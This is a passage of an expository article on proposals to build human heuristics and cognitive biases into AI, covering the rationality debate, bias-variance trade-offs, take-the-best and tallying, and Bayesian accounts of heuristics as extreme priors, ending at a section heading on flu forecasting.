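# Building human heuristics and cognitive biases into AI decision-making

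## What does it mean to build human heuristics and biases into a machine?

A heuristic is a decision rule that ignores part of the available information. People use such rules all the time. To catch a high ball, for example, baseball outfielders fix their gaze on it, start running, and adjust their speed to keep the angle of gaze constant. This takes them to the landing spot without their having to calculate it from the ball's speed, spin and angle and the wind. Dogs catching a Frisbee and bats chasing prey also keep this angle constant, as Gigerenzer and Brighton report in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009).

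In the early 2020s, several researchers proposed that designers of artificial intelligence (AI) deliberately copy some of these human shortcuts, including a few that psychologists usually list as errors. This would be a change for engineers, who tend to treat bias as a fault to remove. They have also often improved machine learning systems, which find patterns in data instead of following hand-written rules, by adding data and computation.

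Developers may build a human bias into a program because it suits a task. A program may also learn an unwanted bias from text or decisions that people produced. In a third case, a program models its user's biases without having them itself. For example, a budgeting app can predict that its user will overspend in December and still add up the spending correctly. Evidence about one of these cases is of little use for understanding the others, but the literature often treats them as the same.

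### Three meanings of "bias"

Different research communities use the word "bias" to mean different things. *Why we need biased AI* (Fabi and Hagendorff, 2022) distinguishes three meanings.

In work on fairness, bias means that a system treats some people unjustly. One suspected case is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts have consulted on more than a million defendants. It uses more than 130 undisclosed variables, and Gigerenzer (2023) notes in *Psychological AI* that members of minorities may suspect hidden prejudice in those variables.

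An inductive bias is the set of assumptions that lets a learning algorithm generalise beyond its training data. For example, a program that labels a new photograph by copying the label of the most similar photographs in its memory assumes that similar photographs have the same label, which the data alone cannot establish.

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of human judgement from a stated standard of logic, probability or expected utility (the value of an option's outcomes, each weighted by its probability). In anchoring, for example, people's estimates shift towards an arbitrary number they encountered first. In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) recall that they had shown this effect by asking people to guess how many African nations belong to the United Nations.

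No program can learn without an inductive bias, and no inductive bias is best for every problem. For example, suppose that three yes-or-no facts describe each patient, which makes eight kinds of patient, and that a program has seen the right diagnosis for seven of them. Two rules covering all eight kinds fit those diagnoses, one classifying the eighth kind as ill and the other as healthy. If both rules are equally likely, any guess about the eighth kind is right half the time. The computer scientist David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem generalizes this result. Averaged over every possible problem, all learning algorithms predict unseen cases equally well, so an algorithm that does better on some problems does worse on others. Fabi and Hagendorff briefly cite the theorem as a reason why nobody can define one best inductive bias for tasks that differ from the training data. The theorem only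 partly supports their case, because a machine does need assumptions, but the theorem gives no reason to expect human assumptions to be good ones. Whether they are good depends on which problems the machine actually faces.

A heuristic is different from a cognitive bias, although *BIASeD* (Gulati, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) uses the terms interchangeably. The heuristic is a rule, and the bias is the pattern of error that appears when the rule's results are compared with a standard. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) gives the example of judging distance by sharpness. People take blurred objects to be far away, so they overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on clear days. A designer who wants to "implement a bias" first has to find the rule behind it. Psychologists have catalogued about 200 biases but have no accepted theory of where they come from.

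### Deciding with limits

The subject began in the 1950s with the work of Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer. His term "bounded rationality" means deciding well with limited information, time and computation. One way to do this is to satisfice, or take the first option that meets a set standard instead of searching for the best one. A satisficing house buyer decides what would be good enough, views houses one after another and buys the first that qualifies. If the search goes badly, the buyer can lower the standard.

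Simon thought that such rules do more than make up for weak brains. Some problems have too many possibilities for any computer to check them all. Gigerenzer (2024) points out in *The rationality wars* that a traveller who wants the shortest round trip through *n* towns has (*n* − 1)!/2 routes to choose from, which for 61 towns is more than the estimated number of atoms in the universe. He calls a problem "intractable" if it has a best answer that neither people nor computers can compute. Chess is the usual example.

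Most of the argument for heuristics depends on the distinction between risk and uncertainty, which the economist Frank Knight drew in 1921. Under risk, the decision maker knows all the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as at a roulette table. Under uncertainty, the decision maker does not know them all, and they may change. A firm that launches a new kind of product, for example, cannot even list everything that might happen. Leonard Savage, who worked out the axioms of expected utility theory, called a setting where every possible future state and consequence is known a "small world", and he thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory beyond such worlds. Inconsistent use of the terms has caused confusion. Gigerenzer complains that Tversky and Kahneman also wrote "uncertainty" for lotteries and dice, which are cases of risk.

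Gigerenzer calls his position ecological rationality, the view that a heuristic is good or bad only relative to the environment where it is used. He illustrates it with a parent who must choose between letting a child swim in a river and letting the child climb trees. Among many hundred children, one has had an accident in the river and a dozen have fallen out of trees, but yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. One more case hardly changes the long-run average, which still favours the river, while a parent who goes by the latest news will choose the trees. For someone choosing a car, going by the news that a neighbour's Volvo broke down looks like a plain mistake. A statistical model that allows for sudden change would also keep the child out of the river, but somebody has to think of the crocodile before putting it in the model, and under real uncertainty nobody has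 a full list of what could happen.

### Error or good sense?

Whether a human bias is worth copying depends partly on whether it is a mistake, and psychologists have disagreed about that for decades. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky compared people's answers with the rules of logic and probability and treated systematic departures as errors. In their best-known problem, people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most people pick the second answer, but it cannot be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

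Gigerenzer (1996) objected in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* that this standard is too narrow. Some statisticians refuse to apply probability to single events such as Linda's career. In ordinary English, "probable" can also mean "plausible", and a sensible listener may take "bank teller" to imply that Linda is not a feminist. When researchers instead ask how many out of a hundred women fitting Linda's description are bank tellers, and how many are feminist bank tellers, the error rate falls from about 85% to 20% or less.

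Kahneman and Tversky had found this kind of effect themselves. In a question about men with heart attacks, 65% of people broke the rule when they estimated percentages, and 25% did when they estimated counts. They explained that counts make it easy to see that one group is part of another. To test this, they asked separate groups of Stanford students about 1,000 women like Linda. Of the students who saw both categories, 64% obeyed the rule. Among students who saw only one, the typical estimate was "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers and 13 to 20 for all bank tellers. Gigerenzer replied that no individual had contradicted himself or herself. That may clear the students of irrationality, but it would be a weak defense of a machine, because a single program can receive the two questions on different days and contradict itself.

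The two camps also interpreted the data from a second experiment differently. Participants judged whether a short description fitted an engineer or a lawyer, knowing the mix of the two professions in the group it came from. In the original study, they made little use of that mix. Gigerenzer and his colleagues had participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves, and he concluded that the neglect largely disappeared. Kahneman and Tversky reanalyzed his data and found that judgments of all six informative descriptions still missed the correct answer in the direction they had predicted, by 6.6% to 15.5%, so it seems fairer to say that the neglect was reduced.

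The two sides concede more to each other than their tone suggests. Tversky and Kahneman called heuristics "highly economical and usually effective" from the start. By 1996 they accepted that people generally underweight background frequencies but do not ignore them, and that asking for counts sometimes prevents errors. Gigerenzer has no doubt that judgements of frequency can fail. He credits his opponents with bringing heuristics to social scientists' attention, agrees that people make poor decisions, and treats logic and probability theory as the right tools for small worlds.

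In *Ending the Rationality Wars*, the philosophers Samuels, Stich and Bishop tried to end the dispute. According to Gigerenzer, they treated it as a disagreement about how much rationality people have, with one camp seeing the glass as half empty and the other as half full. He replies that the dispute is about what counts as good reasoning. Gigerenzer acknowledges that he is a party to the dispute, but Kahneman and Tversky agreed with him on this point. In their discussion of confidence, they described the disagreement as "normative, not descriptive".

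A designer can set much of this aside, because a program's forecasts can be scored once the outcomes are known, without settling what "probable" means. Gigerenzer's other complaint matters more in practice. Labels such as "representativeness" (judging by resemblance) and "availability" (judging by what comes easily to mind) specify neither the conditions that trigger the heuristic nor the steps it follows. Kahneman and Tversky replied that much good psychology is equally loose, which is true, but a programmer needs those details to implement a heuristic. The heuristics that exist as algorithms come from Simon, from Tversky's earlier work on choice and from Gigerenzer's group.

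### The proposals

Fabi and Hagendorff want designers to turn human cognitive biases into inductive biases. Their 2022 preprint later appeared in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* as Hagendorff and Fabi (2024). They argue that people have little time, and therefore little data, as well as little computing power and no way to copy knowledge directly from one brain to another. Cognitive biases, they argue, help people cope with these limits and learn a lot from a little. Machines don't face the same limits. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on so much text that a person would need 5,000 years to speak it all. Giving a machine less data would not make it clever, so designers have to deliberately build in the assumptions that let people manage with less.

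Fabi and Hagendorff argue that building in human heuristics and biases should help in uncertain and changing settings. There, a complex model stays fitted to old data and to accidental patterns in them (the bias–variance trade-off gives the statistical reason), whereas a simpler rule adapts. But they add that applications that handle closed problems with nearly unlimited computation, and that meet no significant novelty, can "presumably not profit" from imitating human biases. Their examples of stable environments are chess and Go, where complex methods succeed given plenty of data.

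They do not offer a design. They describe parts of the paper as speculative and admit that how to combine simple heuristics with machine learning in detail "remains unclear". They found two explicit attempts to do so. In one, Gadzinski and Castello paired short decision trees for loan applications with groups of neural networks, so that crossing a threshold produced a probability of repayment instead of a yes or no. In the other, Taniguchi, Sato and Shirakawa modified a standard spam filter using two habits that psychologists ascribe to people: inferring "if b, then a" from "if a, then b", and assuming that a thing with one name cannot also have another. The modified filter beat existing algorithms on small, skewed sets of messages. This result is encouraging but gives only narrow support for a general programme.

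In the second half of the preprint, Fabi and Hagendorff suggest training machines on selected data. For example, self-driving cars would be trained only on the behaviour of safe and considerate drivers. This proposal is about whose behaviour a machine should learn from, and it could succeed or fail independently of the argument about cognitive biases.

Gigerenzer defines "psychological AI" more precisely, as the use of psychological principles in the design of algorithms. He excludes brain biology and resemblances noticed only afterward. He bases the scope of psychological AI on his stable-world principle, which holds that complex algorithms do best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data, while human intelligence evolved to deal with uncertainty. His leading example is a flu forecast that repeats last week's figure.

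Gigerenzer presents the idea as a revival. In a talk with the same title, Gigerenzer (2021) described it as an elaboration of Simon's original vision of AI, which was to study the heuristics of experts and program them into computers. *Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* also traces the heuristics in the Logic Theorist, an early program by Simon and Allen Newell, to psychology. But the original approach had a poor record in chess, the domain Simon chose. He studied chess masters closely and predicted in 1958 that a computer would beat the world champion within ten years. That didn't happen until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue won through speed of calculation, with some help from chess experts in tuning how it evaluated positions. Gigerenzer concedes that the big successes of AI in general "made little use of psychology", and he counts GPT-4 among them.

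His explanation is that Simon picked a stable problem. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with his claim elsewhere that heuristics are the tools for intractable problems as well as uncertain ones, since his example of an intractable problem is chess. He partly acknowledges this difficulty when he discusses the computer game Tetris, which has fixed rules but far too many positions to examine. Researchers have used the conditions under which simple heuristics work to shrink the search in Tetris, and he takes this as a sign that the core domain may be broader than he assumed. The boundary of psychological AI is therefore less clear than the stable-world principle implies.

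Gulati and colleagues make the broadest proposal. In BIASeD, presented at a 2022 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, they call for systems that "model, understand and possibly replicate" human cognitive biases. They select 20 biases and sort them by the stage of thought they affect, from the way information reaches a person to the final decision. They then propose research on how biases show up when people deal with machines, whether algorithms could benefit from having biases, and how to model biases computationally. Only the second of these areas is about building biases into machines, and its main evidence is again the work of Taniguchi and colleagues. BIASeD is mainly a research agenda for machines that understand human bias, and most of the entries in its tables are open questions about people, such as whether a system could spot when its user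 is about to misjudge a probability.

### Does "human" add anything?

Every learner needs an inductive bias, so all learning machines are already biased. The proposal to build in human biases therefore adds something only if human biases are a particularly good place to look for useful ones.

Fabi and Hagendorff weaken their case by counting too much as human. They describe two standard techniques as cognitive biases that engineers implemented without noticing. Early stopping ends training before a network has fitted every quirk of its data, which they liken to the human shortage of time. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. They even treat shortcut learning, in which a network relies on one convenient clue, as a heuristic that the network found by itself. The likeness is loose, because a heuristic ignores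 the same kind of information in every decision, whereas a network trained with dropout normally uses all its units once training is over. If everything that restrains a learner counts as a human bias, then engineers have been following the advice to build in human biases for years, without using psychology. Gigerenzer's definition is more useful because it excludes such cases by requiring the psychology to come before the algorithm.

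*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* gives a mathematical account of heuristics as learners with infinitely strong priors, a prior being what a learner assumes before it sees any data. No amount of data can change an infinitely strong prior, so a rule that counts every clue equally will go on doing so after a million cases have shown that one clue matters most. On this analysis, a prior of finite strength, which starts from a similar assumption but can be revised by evidence, will usually do better. If that is right, the human rule is at one extreme of a scale of prior strength, and a designer who wants accuracy should normally choose a point between the extremes.

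In pure prediction, then, a rule's human origin matters only modestly. Human heuristics rest on assumptions that have served people well in a changeable world, so a designer with little data has reason to try them early. Their origin shouldn't count when they are tested, though, and a rule from psychology should have to beat an equally simple rule from statistics. Resemblance to human thinking matters more where people are part of the task. A doctor may need to follow a program's reasoning, and a negotiation trainer may need an opponent designed to behave like a person, which includes rejecting an unfair offer out of indignation, as people often do in experiments even when they lose money by it.

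Advocates tend to present the benefits as a package, but each of the reasons offered needs its own evidence:

- Where the future differs from the past, a simple rule may predict more accurately than a complex model.
- Good built-in assumptions may let a program learn from few examples.
- Ignoring information saves computation and energy, though Gigerenzer's group regards this as a by-product.
- A rule that overlooks detail also overlooks noise, and can adjust quickly when conditions change.
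- People can understand and check a short rule more easily than a neural network.
- A machine that shares or at least understands human biases may work better with human partners.
- A system that stops at "good enough" may do less damage than one that pushes a goal to its limit.

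## How can a rule that ignores information predict better?

A forecaster who uses a piece of information has to decide how much weight to give it. That weight is usually estimated from past cases, which reflect chance as well as lasting patterns. Ignoring the information gives up whatever it could have contributed, but it also removes the risk of weighting it wrongly. When past cases are few or noisy, errors in the weight can reduce accuracy more than the information improves it.

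### Bias, variance and noise

Statisticians split the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

If a method learns separately from each of many samples of the same size and source, and makes one prediction each time, its bias is the difference between the average prediction and the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the predictions from their own average, so it measures how much the prediction depends on the sample. Noise is random variation in the outcome itself, which no method can predict. A method can have high bias in this sense without involving any fallacy that a psychologist would recognise.

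Suppose that the true value of some quantity is 0.3, and that each measurement of it includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster reports the average of the measurements. The average has no bias, and with *n* measurements its variance is 1/*n*, so its expected squared error is 0.20 with 5 measurements and 0.05 with 20. Another forecaster ignores the measurements and always answers 0. This answer has no variance and a bias of 0.3, so its error is 0.3² = 0.09 however many measurements there are. With 5 measurements, then, the forecaster who throws away all the data has less than half the error of the one who uses it. They draw level at about 11 measurements, where 1/*n* is about 0.09, and after that the average is better. (These errors are distances from the true value. Anyone predicting the next measurement would have to add the same noise, 1, to both.)

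Always answering 0 does well only because the true value is close to 0. If the true value were 3, this rule would have a squared error of 9, and a single measurement would be far better. Ignoring data therefore improves predictions when the data are scarce or noisy and the assumption that replaces them is roughly right.

The same thing happens with models that learn. Gigerenzer and Brighton fitted polynomials to random samples of 30 days from London's temperature record for 2000. The higher a polynomial's degree, the more often its curve can bend. Higher degrees always fitted the sample more closely, but a curve of degree 4 best predicted the temperature on new days. They then invented a place whose true temperature curve had degree 3 and added noise to it. There, a curve of degree 2 predicted better than one of degree 10, even though only the degree-10 curve can take the true shape. Averaged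 over many samples, the degree-10 curve was right, but in any one sample it also fitted the noise.

Brighton (2020), in *Statistical foundations of ecological rationality*, finds a similar crossover when predicting where a burglar lived from the locations of 15 burglaries he committed in Baltimore County, Maryland, while living at one address. A simple method guesses the average position of the crimes. A more complex one gives every cell of the map a probability of containing the home, assuming that offenders commit fewer crimes farther from home. With all 15 locations, the complex method found the home almost exactly, while the simple method was about 1.5 km off. But when Brighton gave both methods random subsets of the crimes, the simple method had the smaller error when the subset contained fewer than nine crimes. Its estimate was badly biased at every sample size but varied little from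 one subset to the next.

Data from one burglar can show that such a crossover occurs outside textbooks, but not how common it is. The subsets also came from the same 15 crimes, so the larger ones were nearly identical and any method would have had little variance on them. More broadly, Brighton complains that researchers who compare such methods rarely separate bias from variance. He calls the habit of reducing bias while neglecting variance the "bias bias".

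### Three rules as procedures

The best-studied heuristic of this kind is take-the-best. *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way* (Gigerenzer and Goldstein, 1996) introduced it as a model of how people make inferences with limited time and knowledge. Take-the-best compares two objects, for example to infer which of two cities has more inhabitants. It uses cues, which are facts that point towards one object or the other, such as whether a city has a top-league football team.

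Each cue has a validity, which is its success rate in past comparisons where it pointed one way or the other. If a cue gave the right answer *R* times and the wrong answer *W* times, its validity is *R*/(*R* + *W*). Comparisons in which both cities have a team, or neither does, don't count. A cue that was right in four comparisons out of five has a validity of 0.8. The rule then has three steps:

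1. Search: look at the cues one at a time, starting with the most valid.
2. Stop: end the search at the first cue on which the two objects differ.
3. Decide: choose the object that this cue favours. If the objects differ on no cue, guess.

Take-the-best leaves out information in two ways. It ignores all cues after the deciding one. It also ranks each cue by its own past accuracy, regardless of whether the cue repeats information from an earlier one.

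Tallying looks at every cue but ignores how much each one matters:

1. Note which object each cue favours.
2. Count the cues in favour of each object.
3. Choose the object with the higher count. If the counts are equal, guess.

To use tallying, a person needs to know only the direction of each cue, for example that a higher income makes loan repayment more likely. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026), which writes both rules as computer code, points out that stretching or compressing a cue's scale does not affect tallying if the values stay in the same order. Replacing income with its logarithm would therefore change nothing, and a large difference in income counts no more than a small one.

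Early work summarised by Gigerenzer and Brighton suggested that tallying, which gives every cue equal weight, does well when the outcome is hard to predict, when there are ten or fewer cases per cue, and when the cues are correlated. The first two conditions make it hard to estimate weights accurately. Correlation makes errors in the weights matter less, because a cue with too much weight can partly make up for a related cue with too little.

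A fast-and-frugal tree classifies a single object instead of comparing two. As Neth and Gigerenzer (2015), in *Heuristics*, describe it, the user goes through the cues in order and stops as soon as one of them permits a classification. A bank might use the following tree to screen card payments:

1. Has the customer reported the card stolen? If yes, block the payment. If no, continue.
2. Has the customer paid this shop before? If yes, allow the payment. If no, continue.
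3. Is the amount above $500? If yes, block the payment. If no, allow it.

Every question has at least one answer that ends in a decision, so three questions produce only four possible outcomes, whereas a full tree that always asked all three would have eight. But a later cue cannot reverse a decision based on an earlier one, so this tree approves a $50,000 payment to a familiar shop.

Researchers usually compare these rules with a weighted sum, which multiplies each cue by its importance and adds up the results. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (2026) describes the weighted sum as fully compensatory, meaning that an object can make up for scoring worse on an important cue by scoring better on several lesser ones. Take-the-best never allows this, so the worry is that it will choose wrongly whenever the lesser cues should outweigh the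 important one.

### When ignoring the other cues costs nothing

In some settings, the less important cues can never outweigh a more important one. Suppose the correct weighted sum gives three yes-or-no cues weights of 4, 2 and 1. An object that wins on the first cue gains 4 points, and the other can gain at most 2 + 1 = 3. If they tie on the first cue, the second is worth 2 points and the third only 1. The first cue on which two objects differ therefore always decides the sum, so take-the-best gives the same answer as the full calculation if it checks the cues in this order. People compare whole numbers of equal length the same way, by looking at the first digit that differs.

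Weights like these are called noncompensatory, which means that each weight is larger than the sum of all the later ones. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, the guarantee no longer holds. An option with only the first feature scores 4, and an option with only the other two scores 5. Take-the-best stops at the first cue and picks the option with the lower score.

That is the rule's only mistake, however. Three yes-or-no cues allow eight kinds of object, and so 28 pairs of different kinds, and the rule makes the same choice as the weighted sum on 27 of them. Noncompensatory weights guarantee complete agreement, but the rule can come close without them.

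Dominance explains much of this. One option simply dominates another if it is at least as good on every cue and better on at least one. Any sensible weights will then favour it, and so will take-the-best and tallying. But simple dominance becomes rare as the number of cues grows. If fair coin flips set ten yes-or-no cues for each of two options, one option would match or beat the other on all ten only about 11% of the time.

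Cumulative dominance is a weaker condition that requires only that the user can rank the cues by importance. The user compares the options' running totals, starting with the most important cue, instead of comparing the options cue by cue. *Cumulative Dominance and Heuristic Performance in Binary Multi-Attribute Choice* (Baucells Alibés, Carrasco López and Hogarth, 2006) gives the example of an option with features (1, 0, 1) and another with (0, 1, 1). Neither simply dominates the other. But the running totals are 1, 1, 2 for the first option and 0, 1, 2 for the second, so the first is never behind and must be at least as good whatever the exact weights are.

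The reason is a rearrangement of the weighted sum. Write *d*₁, *d*₂ and *d*₃ for the differences between two options on three cues, and *w*₁ ≥ *w*₂ ≥ *w*₃ ≥ 0 for the weights. Then

*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ = (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*d*₁ + (*w*₂ − *w*₃)(*d*₁ + *d*₂) + *w*₃(*d*₁ + *d*₂ + *d*₃)

The multipliers on the right cannot be negative, because the weights never increase. So if no running total of the differences is negative, the whole sum cannot be negative. Take-the-best will agree, since the first nonzero difference must then be positive. In the pair above where it failed, (1, 0, 0) against (0, 1, 1), the running totals are 1, 1, 1 and 0, 1, 2. The second option overtakes the first at the last cue, so the answer depends on the exact weights.

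When two options are compared on ten cues, each set by a coin flip, one option cumulatively dominates or equals the other about 67% of the time. Baucells Alibés and colleagues prove more generally that cumulative dominance stays fairly common even with many cues, whether the cues are independent or good features tend to occur together. They conclude that cumulative dominance, rather than simple dominance, explains the success of rules like take-the-best. It can also help a hiring committee settle many comparisons when its members agree on which qualities matter most, but not on how much each one matters.

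Real data may not behave like coin flips, so Şimşek (2013), in *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics*, measured these conditions in 51 datasets from fields including medicine, sport, ecology and business. The datasets had between 3 and 21 cues. Şimşek fitted a weighted sum to each one, using a method that discourages extreme weights, and applied it to pairs of objects left out of the fitting. Şimşek analyzed both the original data and a version that reduced every numerical cue to "high" or "low". The table gives the average share of pairs that met each condition, counting ties as dominance.

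| Condition | Original data | High/low data |
|---|---|---|
| Simple dominance | 25% | 51% |
| Cumulative dominance | 58% | 87% |
| First differing cue agrees with the weighted sum | 83% | 93% |

On average, only 17% of the models fitted to the high/low data had noncompensatory weights, and in 32 of the 51 datasets fewer than 1% did. But the first differing cue nearly always led to the same choice as the full sum, as in the example with weights of 4, 3 and 2. In the median dataset, deciding by that cue alone was 96% as accurate as the weighted sum on the original data, and equally accurate on the high/low data.

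These figures make simple rules look better than they should, for two reasons. Reducing the cues to "high" and "low" lowered the weighted sum's average accuracy from 79% to 74%, so part of the near-perfect agreement comes from comparing simple rules with a less accurate weighted sum. More importantly, Şimşek took the order and direction of the cues from the fitted weighted sum. Someone using a heuristic on its own would have to get them from past cases or from somebody's knowledge. Şimşek therefore says only that the conditions make it possible for heuristics to succeed, and doesn't claim that any particular heuristic does.

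The dominance results show that ignoring cues often adds little to the bias term of the error formula, but they do not explain how take-the-best could do better than a more complete model. Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that nearly all the competing methods can reproduce any pattern of answers that take-the-best can give, so take-the-best has no advantage over them in bias and can predict more accurately only through lower variance.

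One test of this compared take-the-best with a "greedy" version that orders the cues more carefully. After choosing the best cue, the greedy version reassesses the remaining cues on the cases that cue left undecided, and repeats this for each later choice. This fits known cases better but requires many more estimates from the same data. Plain take-the-best predicted better in an artificial environment where every cue was as closely related to the outcome as possible and the cues differed in how often they separated two objects. The greedy version predicted better in another environment, with unrelated cues and noncompensatory weights. Take-the-best had no bias in either environment, and almost all of the difference between the two versions came from variance. So even noncompensatory weights, which make take-the-best exactly right when the order of the cues is known, do not guarantee that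 it will beat a rival when it has to learn the order from a sample.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

If the advantage comes from lower variance, a forecaster can also get it by giving information less weight instead of discarding it.

In the measurement example, this would mean reporting half of the average. The expected squared error is then 0.0725 with 5 measurements and 0.035 with 20. Half of the average has a lower expected error than both the full average and always answering 0 for any number of measurements from 4 to 33. A forecaster can also multiply the average by any other number *s* between 0 and 1, which gives an error of *s*²/*n* + (1 − *s*)² × 0.09. Setting *s* to 0 removes the variance and setting it to 1 removes the bias, but the total error is smallest somewhere in between. *The Early Roots of Statistical Learning in the Psychometric Literature* (2019) traces this kind of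 calculation through decades of work on psychological testing. Researchers in that field were already arguing in the 1970s about whether equal weights are beneficial in almost any circumstances or only in very limited ones.

*Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, by Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love (2018), applies the idea to tallying and take-the-best. The starting point is ridge regression, a standard way of restraining a weighted sum. Ordinary regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error on the training data. Ridge regression minimises

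squared error on the training data + *θ* × (sum of the squared weights)

The number *θ* sets the penalty on large weights. Mathematically, this is the same as giving the model a prior centred on zero that gets stronger as *θ* increases.

Parpart and her colleagues also assume that the direction of every cue is known in advance. As the prior gets stronger, all the weights shrink towards zero, but the ratios between them approach 1. A choice between two objects depends only on those ratios, since halving every weight leaves the winner unchanged. In the limit, every cue counts equally, which is tallying. With no prior, the model is ordinary regression restricted to weights with the right signs.

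To derive take-the-best, they use a prior that acts on the relationships between cues instead. When this prior is strong, the model weights each cue by how well it predicts on its own, as validity does. When it is infinitely strong, choosing the option favored by the strongest cue that differs between the options gives take-the-best, and choosing the option favored by most cues gives tallying. With no prior, both versions reduce to ordinary regression, which takes full account of overlap between cues. The strength of the prior is therefore a scale with the two heuristics at one end and ordinary regression at the other, and researchers can test any point along it.

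They did so on 20 datasets that Gigerenzer's group had used to demonstrate the strength of heuristics, on topics from house prices to the sleep of mammals. The models learned from 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and predicted the rest, and each test was repeated with 1,000 random divisions of the data. When the models had to learn the direction of the cues from 10 or 20 comparisons, tallying beat ordinary regression in 11 of the 20 datasets and take-the-best beat it in 18. But models with a prior of intermediate strength generally did better than either extreme. For tallying, this was true in all 20 datasets. The main text reports the same for take-the-best, but the appendix says "usually", so the weaker claim is safer.

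A rule that ignores information can predict better than a standard method that uses it, and Parpart and her colleagues reproduced this "less is more" effect. The heuristic beat ordinary regression because regression fit a small sample too closely. A model that fit the sample somewhat less closely usually beat both. It therefore doesn't follow that, where the effect holds, minds would gain nothing from complex strategies even if thinking took no effort, as Gigerenzer and Brighton had claimed.

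When the researchers supplied the correct direction of every cue, tallying lost its advantage over regression at every sample size. Much of regression's error on small samples had come from weights with the wrong sign, such as one implying that an extra bedroom makes a house cheaper. A user who can rule out such mistakes with common sense has less need to ignore the data.

### The reply from ecological rationality

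Besides reporting simulations, Parpart and her colleagues argue that in the Bayesian framework more information can never hurt a correctly specified model, because such a model gives the prior and the data exactly the right weight. Brighton replies to arguments of this kind that nobody can specify the model correctly under real uncertainty. An optimal balance between the prior and the data exists only relative to a known distribution of possible worlds, and he thinks it is often more rational to treat that distribution as non-existent than to build a theory on it.

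Brighton draws on the statistician Leo Breiman's distinction between two approaches. Some statisticians propose a model of how the data arose and derive the best procedure from it. Others treat the source of the data as unknown and compare how well different procedures predict. Brighton places ecological rationality in the second group. Its researchers claim that a heuristic predicts better than certain rivals in a certain environment, not that it is the best possible.

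This is a good reply to the general argument but a weaker one to the simulations. The intermediate models had the best predictive accuracy, which is Brighton's own standard, and they used a simple bell-shaped prior that nobody had matched to the data on house prices or mammal sleep.

A more serious difficulty is that someone has to choose how strong the prior should be. The researchers ran each model at about 20 strengths and compared the accuracies on the test cases, so they learned which strength was best only afterwards, whereas a forecaster has to choose beforehand. In the measurement example, suppose the true value is 0.05 instead of 0.3 and there are 5 measurements. Always answering 0 now has an error of 0.0025, while reporting half of the average has an error of about 0.05, twenty times as much. The ideal multiplier would beat the constant answer, but only by reducing the error from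 0.00250 to 0.00247. A forecaster who tries to improve on ignoring the data could therefore make the error much larger, and has almost nothing to gain.

How often this happens in practice is unclear. In the 20 datasets, the best strength stayed roughly the same whether the model had learned from 10 comparisons or 115, so a setting that has worked in one field will probably keep working there while conditions stay the same. Likewise, in the measurement example with a true value of 0.3, the same prior, centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, gives the best multiplier for both 5 measurements (0.31) and 20 (0.64).

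Conditions may change, though, and random splits of a dataset cannot show what happens when they do. *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes out-of-sample tests, where the training and test cases come from the same population, from out-of-population tests, where the test cases come from another place or from the future. All the simulations by Parpart and her colleagues were out-of-sample tests, and the test pairs even included objects from the training data. When the researchers kept the training and test objects separate, accuracy fell by a few percentage points for every model and the heuristics gained a small advantage.

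Change can also reverse the usual roles of bias and variance. Katsikopoulos and colleagues describe an analysis by Castle of a series whose average level shifts without the forecaster noticing. Suppose weekly sales have long hovered around 100, and a good model fitted to them predicts that any departure from 100 will shrink by half within a week. The normal level then rises to 200. Once sales reach 200, a rule that repeats the latest figure predicts 200, while the model predicts 150. In Castle's analysis, the simple rule has no expected bias in the period after the shift, while the formerly optimal model does, because only the model still relies on the old average. How much this helps with real forecasts has to be tested on data.

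Katsikopoulos and colleagues also note that a rule with no free parameters cannot overfit. This is true, but it rules out only error from variance. For example, a rule that always answers 0 cannot overfit, but it is useless if the true value is 3. The guarantee also doesn't cover take-the-best when it has to learn the order of its cues from a sample.

The two positions are compatible in practice, and Katsikopoulos and colleagues accept that the choice between heuristics and complex models need not be either-or. Jones and Love have since turned the idea into a working method. Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love (2020), in *Robust priors for regularized regression*, replace ridge regression's starting assumption. Ridge regression pulls every weight towards zero, as if no cue had any connection with the outcome, which is an odd thing to believe about, say, the quality of a house and the experience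 of its builders. Their version first fits tallying or take-the-best to the training data and then minimises

squared error on the training data + *θ* × (squared distance of the weights from the heuristic's weights)

The model behaves much like the heuristic when it has little data, but with more data it can learn that some cues matter more than others or that two of them overlap. The method represents take-the-best with weights that double from each cue to the next more valid one, such as 1, 2, 4.

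The main benefit is protection against a badly chosen *θ*. On the same 20 datasets, with 50 training pairs each, ridge regression lost accuracy when the penalty was high, because the penalty pulled the model towards meaningless weights. The versions built on heuristics stayed accurate at every penalty strength, because an excessive penalty could at worst turn them back into tallying or take-the-best. With an arbitrary target, made by shuffling the weights from an ordinary regression among the cues, the model lost this robustness.

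For a designer with a computer and some data, this is a better use of a human heuristic than copying it. The plain rule may still be preferable because it needs less computation or because people can check it, but neither advantage makes it more accurate. It may also be safer where the future is likely to differ sharply from the past. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues did not test that case in these comparisons, since their training and test pairs came from the same datasets.

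## Do simple heuristics outperform machine learning on real forecasts?

The case for simple rules in a changing world depends on testing their forecasts against later events. In Gigerenzer's main example, a rule that repeats last week's flu figure as its forecast beat a Google system whose engineers had searched through 50 million queries.

### Google Flu Trends and last week's figure

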